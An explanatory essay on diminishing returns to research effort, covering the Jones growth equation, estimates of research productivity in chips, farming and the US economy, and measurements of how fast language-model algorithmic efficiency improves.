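# Diminishing returns to AI research effort, and what steady past progress tells forecasters

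## What diminishing returns to research effort means

*Research effort* (E) in artificial intelligence consists of researchers, the computing power they use to test ideas and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. Returns to this effort diminish when each additional unit yields less progress than the one before. Growth economists have had a standard model of this since the 1990s. AI forecasters have adopted it because they want to know how much faster AI would improve if companies doubled their researchers, chips or automated labour.

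The model needs a measure of progress, and a common one for AI is *algorithmic efficiency* (A). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute, or amount of calculation, that a developer needs to train an AI system to a given level of capability. If reaching that level took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 today, A has tripled.

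Suppose that A triples every year, and that effort triples every year too.

| Year | Effort during the year | A, from start to end of year | Growth in A | Growth in A per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 200% | 200% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 200% | 67% |
| 3 | 9 | 9 to 27 | 200% | 22% |
| 4 | 27 | 27 to 81 | 200% | 7% |

Here A grows at a constant rate, so it follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *Research productivity*, the percentage growth in A per unit of effort, falls by two thirds every year, but effort grows just fast enough to offset the fall. Someone who saw only the line would have no reason to suspect diminishing returns.

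### Crowding and difficulty

Research productivity can fall for two reasons. The first is that people working at the same time duplicate one another's experiments or wait for one another's results, so a laboratory that doubles its staff overnight gets less than twice the progress that week. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The second reason is that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which leaves harder ones for whoever comes later.

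Crowding depends on how much effort goes in at once, so it would ease if the same people did the same work one after another. Halving the staff would not reduce difficulty, however, because difficulty depends on how far the field has already come.

The equation that keeps crowding and difficulty apart goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones wrote it for the productivity of whole economies; later authors have applied it to computer hardware, farming, medicine and software. In the notation used for AI it reads:

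$$g = \theta \, A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

- g is the growth rate of A: the increase in A per year, divided by A. It is a continuously compounded rate, so a yearly tripling corresponds to g = ln 3, or about 1.1.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale. It equals the growth rate that one unit of effort produces when A is 1.
- λ (*parallel returns*) is the exponent on effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles g. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises g by only 41 per cent. Crowding means a λ below 1.
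- β (*difficulty growth*) is the strength with which further percentage gains get harder as A rises. If β is 1, a doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort can produce; if β is 0.5, it cuts that growth by 29 per cent. Easy ideas going first means a β above 0.

Both exponents describe elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. One per cent more effort raises g by about λ per cent, and one per cent more A lowers g by about β per cent. Some papers write 1 − φ instead of β.

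Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate the equation, note that setting λ = 1 and β = 0 yields the growth model that Romer published in 1990, in which the growth rate is proportional to research effort. In the example above, the growth rate would then triple every year, so A would rise threefold in the first year, 27-fold in the second and almost 20,000-fold in the third. Jones objected to such models because they predict that a larger research effort brings faster growth, which the history of the industrialised economies did not bear out, and the equation no longer makes this prediction when β is positive.

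### How effort adds up over time

The equation gives the speed of progress at one moment. To see what a whole history of research amounts to, multiply both sides by $A^{\beta}$. The left side is then the rate of change of $A^{\beta}$, divided by β, and the right side contains only effort:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\frac{dA^{\beta}}{dt} = \theta E^{\lambda}$$

Summing both sides from time $t_1$ to time $t_2$ gives the accumulated form:

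$$A(t_2)^{\beta} - A(t_1)^{\beta} = \beta\theta \int_{t_1}^{t_2} E(t)^{\lambda}\, dt$$

Research thus adds to a stock, $A^{\beta}$, at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}$. With λ = β = 1 and θ = 2, the formula reproduces the table: research adds 2 × 1 to A in the first year, 2 × 3 in the second and 2 × 9 in the third.

The exponent λ inside the sum represents crowding. If λ = 0.5, four teams working in parallel for one year contribute √4, or 2, while one team working for four years contributes 1 each year, or 4 in total. Running the teams in parallel therefore halves the contribution from the same four team-years.

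If effort stops growing, the stock in the accumulated form rises by the same amount every year. Once the starting level has become negligible, A grows in proportion to $t^{1/\beta}$, where t is the time elapsed. A therefore grows linearly if β is 1, as the square of t if β is 0.5, and as the square root of t if β is 2. In all three cases A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A fixed body of researchers can keep up constant percentage growth only if β is exactly 0, and it can accelerate only if β is negative, so that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Cunningham and colleagues state this condition for acceleration as an elasticity, requiring a one per cent rise in A to raise the absolute yearly gain in A by more than one per cent.

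### Steady growth and the ratio of the exponents

In practice effort has been growing, in AI as in most fields of technology. Suppose it grows at a constant rate n. The long-run growth of A then follows in a few steps:

1. If E grows at rate n, then $E^{\lambda}$ grows at rate λn. This pushes g up.
2. If A grows at rate g, then $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at rate βg. This pulls g down.
3. Because g is the product of these terms and a constant, g itself changes at the percentage rate λn − βg.
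4. g stands still only when that difference is zero, which gives

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, n = r\,n$$

The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research*. Whenever research effort doubles once, A in the long run doubles r times.

The third step also shows why g moves towards this value from any starting point. If g is above rn, difficulty rises faster than the extra effort can offset, so g falls. If g is below rn, the extra effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, so g rises. Economists call the resulting state, in which effort and A both grow at constant percentage rates, a balanced growth path; a plainer name is *steady growth*.

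The approach to the steady state is faster when effort grows faster. Near the steady state, the gap closes at a rate of about λn. With λ = 0.5, half the gap closes in about 15 months if effort triples every year, but in about 35 years if effort grows by 4 per cent a year. A field whose inputs grow very fast should therefore be near its steady path much of the time, provided that the growth is even, while a slow-growing economy may spend decades away from its steady path.

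The size of r translates into growth as follows.

| r | Yearly growth in A if effort triples every year | Yearly growth in effort needed for A to triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 9-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 1.7-fold |

When people supply the research effort, A grows exponentially as long as effort does, and slows down when effort levels off, whatever the value of r. To sustain that growth, effort must grow faster than A if r is below 1, as fast as A if r equals 1, and more slowly than A if r is above 1. The value 1 becomes a threshold only if A itself multiplies effort, as it might if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets E proportional to A, which makes g proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth then speeds up as A increases if λ exceeds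 β, and fades if λ is less than β.

In the opening example, A and effort grow at the same rate, so r is 1. The example doesn't determine λ and β. Both could be 1, 0.5 or 0.2 and the table would look the same, but the reasons for the fall in research productivity would differ. If both are 1, rising difficulty accounts for the whole fall. If both are 0.5, crowding and difficulty each cut productivity by a factor of about 1.7 a year, for a combined factor of 3. If both are 0.2, crowding accounts for most of the fall.

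Forecasters can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but the immediate effect of a sudden increase in research effort depends on λ alone. If a laboratory doubled its effort tomorrow, A would still be at today's level, so β would not yet have any effect and the growth rate would jump by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. That is a doubling if λ is 1, a rise of 41 per cent if it is 0.5 and a rise of 15 per cent if it is 0.2.

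A fall in research productivity is even less informative by itself. In steady growth g is constant, so research productivity, g divided by E, falls exactly as fast as E rises, whatever the value of r. If effort triples every year, productivity falls by two thirds every year, whether r is 0.5 or 2. To distinguish these two cases, we have to compare the fall with the growth of A.

### What "no diminishing returns" would look like

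Over the four years in the opening table, annual effort is 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, and A gains 2, 6, 18 and 54 units. Each unit of effort therefore yields two units of A every year. Someone who measures progress in absolute gains would say that returns in this example do not diminish.

This matters, as an exchange on an internet forum showed. In *Takeoff Speed*, Aaron Roth, a theorist then working on fairness and privacy in machine learning, examined the argument that an AI able to improve itself would set off an intelligence explosion. In what he called a toy model, a system of intelligence I does research at a speed equal to I, and the research accumulates into a total R. Intelligence is a function of that total, I = f(R), and the shape of f represents how strongly returns diminish.

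If f is linear, so that doubling the accumulated research doubles intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Roth treated this as the case without diminishing returns and found that any weaker dependence gave much slower growth. If f is the square root of R, intelligence grows linearly over time, and if f is the cube root, growth slows down. With the logarithm, intelligence was still below 17 after a million time steps. More generally, if f(R) is $R^{\alpha}$ with α below 1, intelligence grows only as a power of time. Roth concluded that an intelligence explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns to effort, which he found unlikely and contrary to experience. He added in a postscript that an α above 1 leads to infinite intelligence in finite time, so growth is exponential only if α is exactly 1.

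A commenter, called Paul later in the thread, disputed the baseline. He pointed out that a linear f means doubling inputs doubles outputs, and that nothing makes this the natural zero point. Before looking at any data, he considered it nearly as natural to assume that a constant amount of extra effort doubles efficiency. He thought that in practice a clever trick more often adds 10 per cent to efficiency than one fixed unit. Roth granted that linear feedback becomes more plausible if breakthroughs bring multiplicative gains, and said he had not thought of that.

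The accumulated form of the Jones equation shows where Roth and the commenter differed. If λ is 1 and A multiplies effort, then A is proportional to accumulated effort raised to the power 1/β, so Roth's α is 1/β, which here is also r. His "no diminishing returns" corresponds to β = 1, where each unit of effort adds the same absolute gain. The commenter's tricks, worth 10 per cent each, correspond to β = 0, where the percentage gain per unit of effort is constant. A field with β between 0 and 1 has diminishing returns by the percentage standard and increasing returns by the absolute one.

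Computer chips appear to be such a field. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) puts the growth in the number of transistors on a chip at 35 per cent a year. At that rate, a chip with a million transistors gains 350,000 in a year and a chip with a billion gains 350 million. If the number of researchers had also grown by 35 per cent a year, each would have added a constant number of transistors. The commenter in Roth's thread held that research investment in semiconductors had also grown exponentially, but much more slowly than output. If so, each unit of investment added an increasing number of transistors but a decreasing percentage. He suspected that this pattern is common in technology, though he conceded that the time series he had in mind do not track inputs.

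Much of the disagreement is about labels, since β has the same value whichever baseline is used. The labels matter, though, when someone reasons from everyday experience. Most people who have done research will agree that it gets harder as a field matures, which supports a β above 0. Roth's conclusion required a β above 1, a far stronger claim that general experience of diminishing returns cannot establish. Growth economists measure research productivity in percentages, so by "ideas are getting harder to find" they mean only that β is positive. Whether r is above or below 1 for AI software has to be estimated.

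### The unit of progress and the unit of effort

Another participant in the thread argued, more radically, that debating which kind of growth to expect has little meaning until someone fixes the scale for measuring intelligence. If one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm is also a measure of intelligence and grows linearly, and the reverse step turns linear growth into exponential growth. A further commenter showed how much the choice of quantity matters even within Roth's model. He plotted accumulated research R, instead of I, as the measure of what the system can do. With the square-root function, R grows as the square of time while I grows linearly. Some kind of faster-than-linear growth then looks almost inevitable. The switch from slower to faster than exponential growth stayed at α = 1.

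As a working rule for choosing among a measure X, its logarithm and its exponential, Erdil and colleagues suggest using the one that eventually grows exponentially when inputs do, because the Jones equation suits measures that behave this way. For example, developers rate chess programs in Elo points, a scale based on game results. To study progress in the chess engine Stockfish, the researchers converted each Elo gain into the factor by which computing time would have had to increase to produce the same gain, and used that factor as A.

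The rule excludes logarithms and exponentials, but it does not single out one unit, because the square of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially. Replacing A by its square halves β and leaves λ unchanged, so it doubles r. The same research can therefore have r = 0.7 in one unit and r = 1.4 in the other, so a statement such as "r is above 1" needs a unit with a physical meaning. For the feedback case, A should be measured so that doubling it doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same hardware. Epoch AI warns that several available measures do not meet this condition, because they measure how efficiently a model is trained or uses data, not how efficiently it runs. For such measures, r = 1 may have no special significance.

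Effort is also hard to measure. For a chess engine, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or all researchers who work on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and dividing the same growth in A by faster growth in effort gives a lower r. Spending is a doubtful measure too. When a field already employs a large share of the available specialists, doubling the budget partly raises their pay, and the people it newly attracts may be less productive than those already there. A count of researchers can also leave out another input that has been growing. In software, the obvious candidate is the computing power used for experiments.

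## Long-run studies of research productivity in other fields

Economists have tracked research effort and progress over several decades in fields much older than AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the most influential of these studies, covered computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. It concluded that research productivity was falling sharply in all of them. The size of the decline differs enormously between fields.

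### How the study measures effort and progress

No one kept a forty-year count of the people trying to improve corn, so Bloom and colleagues estimate research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field's spending rises tenfold while those workers' pay rises fivefold, its research effort has doubled.

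The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), by Bloom and colleagues, shows how much judgement it takes to measure research effort. For chips, they added up the research budgets of more than 35 companies, scaling those of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba by the semiconductor share of each company's patents. For cancer and heart disease, they counted scientific publications instead of spending.

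The unit of progress differs by field: transistors on a chip, harvest per acre, and years of life saved. For the whole economy, the unit is *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

To get from these series to β, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which assumes that crowding does not exist. Dividing the Jones equation by effort then leaves a rise in A as the only reason for research productivity to fall:

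$$\frac{g}{E} = \theta A^{-\beta}$$

If A grows by 2 per cent a year while research productivity falls by 6 per cent a year, β is 3.

### The results by field

The figures below come from a variant calculation in the appendix, in which graduate pay grows one percentage point a year faster than in the main series. Effort then grows more slowly, so research productivity falls about one percentage point a year more slowly than in the main results.

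| Field and measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chips, transistor count | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Chips, TFP of the industry | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 |
| US farming, TFP (US research only) | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| US farming, TFP (worldwide research) | 1980–2010 | −4.5% | 2.7 |
| Corn yield, two effort counts | 1969–2009 | −8.9%, −5.2% | 6.4, 3.8 |
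| Soybean yield, two effort counts | 1969–2009 | −6.3%, −3.4% | 5.5, 2.9 |
| Wheat yield, two effort counts | 1969–2009 | −5.1%, −2.3% | 5.7, 2.6 |
| Cotton yield, two effort counts | 1969–2009 | −2.4%, +2.3% | 1.8, −1.7 |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |
| Listed firms, employment | three decades | −13.5% | 1.7 |
| Listed firms, sales per employee | three decades | −3.4% | 0.8 |

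Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Each crop has two entries because the team compiled two counts of research, one covering only the plants' biological efficiency and a wider one that adds crop protection and maintenance. Switching from the narrower count to the wider one lowers β for corn from 6.4 to 3.8 and reverses its sign for cotton, so that cotton research appears to have become easier. Weather and pests also affect yields, but according to an OECD chapter on this evidence, broader measures of agricultural progress slowed too, and a changing climate or heavier pest burdens cannot easily explain that slowdown.

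New drugs have no β because Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of approvals a year, not by percentage growth. Approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration showed little trend after 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, so the overall decline by 2014 was a factor of 5. This is a harder test than the ones in the table, since even absolute output per researcher fell. If A is the total stock of approved drugs and λ is 1, β must have been above 1.

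Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on a draft of the study, questioned why proportional growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters for chips, where returns diminish only by that benchmark, but not for drugs, where returns diminish in absolute terms too.

### Why chips and the whole economy differ

In the main results, β is 3.1 for the US economy, so r is about 0.32. Doubling research effort therefore raises TFP by about 25 per cent in the long run. For chips, β is 0.2, so r is about 5, and one doubling of effort corresponds to five doublings of the transistor count.

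Research effort grew at similar rates in chipmaking and in the whole economy. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of nearly 7 per cent a year over four decades. Erdil and colleagues estimate that research effort across the whole economy grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014. But the transistor count grew by about 35 per cent a year, while TFP grew by 1.41 per cent.

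Part of the gap comes from the choice of units. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful, and a measure of usefulness that rose more slowly would give a lower r from the same history. The choice of units can't be the main reason, though, because β only rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the chip industry's TFP replaces the transistor count.

The difference in breadth probably matters more. Chips are a single technology with an unusually long run of improvement, whereas aggregate TFP averages over all businesses, including many that research hardly affects. The economy-wide effort series also includes research whose benefits may barely show up in TFP. So r can be low for the economy as a whole and still be high in some parts of it.

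### Separate estimates of crowding and difficulty

If λ were 0.5 instead of the assumed 1, β for the US economy would be closer to 1.6 than to 3.1, while r would stay near 0.32.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, estimate the exponents separately. According to Erdil and colleagues' summary, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows (a small positive β), and Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to effort (a λ well below 1). Crowding would then account for much more of the fall in research productivity than Bloom and colleagues allow.

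The finding on effort is the easier of the two to apply across fields, because λ, unlike β, does not depend on the unit of progress. Studies in this literature measure progress in units as different as patents and TFP, so a pooled β mixes those units. A pooled λ avoids that problem but still depends on how each study counted effort.

### Whether the effort series counts the right people

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases largely based on what data were available. They wanted to include artificial light, which has a good historical price record, but they did not know how to assemble a series of all the relevant research, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper. Chips and crops presumably also draw on outside discoveries, though less obviously. Erdil and colleagues report that earlier critics found the results sensitive to reasonable changes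 in how research effort is measured, especially for chips.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues can compare their spending-based measure of research effort with counts of researchers. A count of US researchers follows their measure closely. Counts that cover all OECD countries, or add China and Russia, imply an equal or larger decline in research productivity.

Erdil and colleagues asked whether measured effort helps to explain US productivity at all. They took Bloom and colleagues' TFP and effort series for 1948 to 2014, added random fluctuations to the Jones equation and estimated both exponents from the data.

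| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r, if λ is positive | 0.25 | 0.06 |

To gauge the uncertainty, they refitted the model to 100 alternative samples generated by bootstrapping. In 6 of the fits λ was negative, implying that extra research slowed progress. The researchers thought this unrealistic and excluded those fits from the last row, where r has a much smaller relative error than either exponent. But at the usual level of statistical significance they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured effort has no influence on TFP.

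The reason is that both series rise smoothly for decades. Their correlation is 0.974, so 67 annual observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three would if the series were uncorrelated. Almost any other quantity that grew steadily after the war might have fitted just as well. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity needs independent reasons to believe it.

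Such reasons are easy to find, and a test this weak is not evidence that research is useless. But its weakness limits what we can conclude from the 0.32. The figure accurately describes how fast two series grew relative to each other. Using it to estimate what additional researchers would achieve requires an assumption that we cannot check with these data.

### Whether productivity statistics capture ideas

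TFP is also a doubtful measure of ideas. Statisticians calculate its growth as the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, so any measurement error ends up in TFP. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates for China after 1978. One puts TFP growth at 3.6 per cent a year and the other at roughly zero, mainly because they use different series for real output. US data are less contentious, but US productivity depends on regulation, market structure and the allocation of workers among firms as well as on ideas.

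In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the production of ideas from their effect on growth. They linked US patents to census records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021. In these data, as in those of Bloom and colleagues, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose.

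Earlier work had found a decline in research productivity, and Fort and colleagues find one too when they restrict the sample to listed firms. But listed firms have become less representative, as their share of patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Even among these firms, the yield per dollar rises when patents are weighted by citations or only breakthrough patents are counted.

They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 1 per cent obtained about 0.26 per cent more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 0.48 per cent. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents do not account for declined. One possible cause they suggest is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers another explanation,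 that ideas have become harder to sell.

This contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because the two teams define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar, an absolute measure, while Bloom and colleagues divide percentage growth by research effort. With λ at 1, patents per dollar can rise while ideas get harder to find in the proportional sense, provided that β is below 1. But if patents represent ideas fairly, the rise is not compatible with a β of 3.1 for the production of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big assumption, since patents cover only some ideas and the others may matter more for growth.

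The two within-firm figures are related to λ and are well below 1, which is consistent with the second meta-analysis. However, they are not causal estimates, and they leave out any crowding between firms.

The dispute affects how much automated research could help the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, contrasts the two views. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth is slow because each researcher yields smaller gains, and a vast supply of automated researchers is the obvious remedy. If the constraint lies elsewhere, more researchers may not relieve it.

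### Whether newer researchers are less able

Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Fort and colleagues describe, show that research productivity falls as more people of varying ability move from production into research. In their account these declines are temporary, whereas difficulty in the Jones equation keeps growing as long as A does.

Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if average graduate pay reflects the ability of the people hired. Bloom and colleagues recognise that wider access to college may have lowered the ability of the average graduate, in which case their method overstates the growth of effort. Their rough correction, shown as a variant in the first table, lowers β for the US economy from 3.1 to 2.5. To explain the entire fall in research productivity, the average researcher's ability would have had to decline by about 5 per cent a year, halving about every 14 years. That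 is hard to believe over eight decades, so declining ability probably explains only part of the fall.

### What carries over to AI

Of the findings from other fields, the direction of the effect is the most likely to apply to AI. Research productivity fell in nearly every series that Bloom and colleagues assembled, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their results alongside complementary evidence from other papers. A forecaster with no data on AI should therefore expect β to be positive for AI software too.

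The size of the effect does not carry over from one field to another. Across the fields in the first table, excluding the negative value for cotton, β ranges from 0.2 to 6.4, and the implied r is below 1 in some fields and above 1 in others. If research effort triples every year, A grows 1.4-fold a year in the long run with the r of the US economy, and more than 200-fold a year with the r of computer chips.

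There is no particular reason for chips and AI software to share a β, because transistor counts and algorithmic efficiency are different units, even though both fields improve quickly and have technical measures of progress. Algorithmic efficiency does avoid most of the objections to TFP, since regulation and market structure don't affect the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Some of the causes may not carry over either. Hiring thousands of people in a few years dilutes a laboratory's talent, but additional copies of one AI system are exactly as able as the first. Copies can still duplicate one another's work, and the problems they work on still get harder.

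## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency because it has no record like the crop yields and transistor counts that Bloom and colleagues could look up. They either track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result, or track capability and work out how much of its growth extra compute cannot explain. For language models, estimates of the improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year, partly because studies count different things as software progress.

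### Fixing the result and measuring the compute

The direct method follows the definition of A. AlexNet was the best image classifier in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented later open-source models and found that by 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A therefore rose from 1 to 44 in seven years, growing by a factor of $44^{1/7}$, or about 1.7, each year. Language models improved faster by a similar measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

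Re-running old systems takes a lot of work, so many studies use published models instead. They select models whose benchmark scores fall within a narrow band and plot training compute against release date. The rate at which the line falls is the growth rate of A.

Few models fall into any one band, however, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone implies that A grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, a year. Anson Ho, who gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), treats such cases as outliers and pays more attention to the median of many lines.

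### Subtracting the contribution of compute

The indirect method treats capability as a function of *effective compute*, the product of A and training compute T. Suppose a test score rises by 5 points whenever a developer doubles T without changing its methods. Over a year the developer quadruples T, which should add 10 points, but the score rises by 20. The other 10 points equal the gain from two more doublings, so A has grown fourfold.

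In general, if s is the number of points that one doubling of effective compute adds,

$$\log_2(\text{growth factor of } A) = \frac{\text{rise in score}}{s} - \log_2(\text{growth factor of } T)$$

A modest error in s causes a large error in the estimated growth of A. If s is 4 instead of 5, the same 20 points amount to five doublings, and A has grown eightfold rather than fourfold. If s is 10, A has not grown at all. Like TFP, A calculated this way is a remainder, so it includes anything else that raised the score.

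A simpler method compares two models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models to calculate how much extra compute would produce the same improvement, and estimates that A grew two- to fivefold a year.

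Ho and colleagues applied the indirect method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the *loss*, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text. Loss depends on the number of parameters N, which are the values that training adjusts, and on the amount of training text D. The researchers let both become more effective with the year Y. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with A and β, their equation is:

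$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{p}}\,e^{-u(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}\,e^{-v(Y-Y_0)}$$

A model of constant size then performs as if it were growing at rate u/p, and a constant amount of text works as if it were growing at rate v/q. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, A grows at the sum of the two rates. In the team's preferred fit, A doubled about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold growth a year, which later authors round to 3. Growth in compute contributed more to the fall in loss than growth in A did.

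This equation assumes that A depends only on the date, although some developers clearly have better methods than others at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit overstates the contribution of compute and understates that of A. If small models enter the dataset only when their methods are unusually good, these errors are reversed. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has argued that the bias could be large in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Ho concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

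### The estimates side by side

Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so both can be used afterwards to estimate A.

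Two more 2025 estimates come from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher's estimate uses lines drawn through models of similar capability.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly growth in A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
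| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16-fold (median); 20-fold (best guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The figures come from Ho's February 2026 compilation. The last two ranges are 80 per cent intervals, and the others are 95 per cent intervals. Ho recalculated the 2024 study's range with updated data, which made it wider than the original.

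*Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Post-training has recently brought large gains. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. This is partly why Ho guesses 10-fold for all training. But developers publish little about post-training compute, so studies that try to include it may still mostly measure pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues say the Whitfill estimate covers all training and give it as 3.5-fold, while Ho classes it as "mostly pre-training" and gives 3-fold.

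Scher's figure is high partly because he draws a line through models of equal capability, which shows how quickly developers can *catch up* with a level that someone has already reached. They can do this by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer trying to exceed the best existing model has no better model to learn from, so fast catch-up progress does not imply equally fast progress at the frontier.

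Estimates depend about as much on the choice of statistical procedure as on the choice of study. For the benchmark scale alone, Ho lists a main estimate of 6-fold, an estimate of 20-fold from an alternative regression, and one of 10-fold from a more direct comparison of models. Individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks, which would make A appear to grow faster than it does for ordinary uses.

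Some of the agreement between estimates may be coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares the eight-month doubling with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, and the falling prices of open models give an estimate of about 3-fold. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, so the last figure may differ from the growth in training efficiency. Ho's own conclusion, that A grows "several times per year", is about as precise as this evidence allows.

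### Gains that grow with scale

These rates don't show which discoveries raised A. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total gain from the contributions of individual discoveries. They started with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

The team began with ablation experiments, in which researchers change one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They used a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, put back older components one at a time, and recorded how much more compute it took to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales signals inside the network. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions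 gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying them, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with an early Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. When the team compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the improvement was only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for changes the team did not test, including better data, bring the total to about 76-fold. That is 1.5-fold a year over eleven years, and it leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

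To see whether larger models benefit more, Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the error that no model can remove. The remainder fell in proportion to $T^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $T^{-0.093}$ for modern Transformers. An LSTM that matches a Transformer trained with compute T therefore needs compute proportional to $T^{0.093/0.067}$. Dividing by T gives the Transformer's advantage:

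$$\frac{T_{\text{LSTM}}}{T} \propto T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx T^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage is 7.9-fold at the loss level of the ablation experiments, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. A Transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so the later improvements seem to help small and large models about equally.

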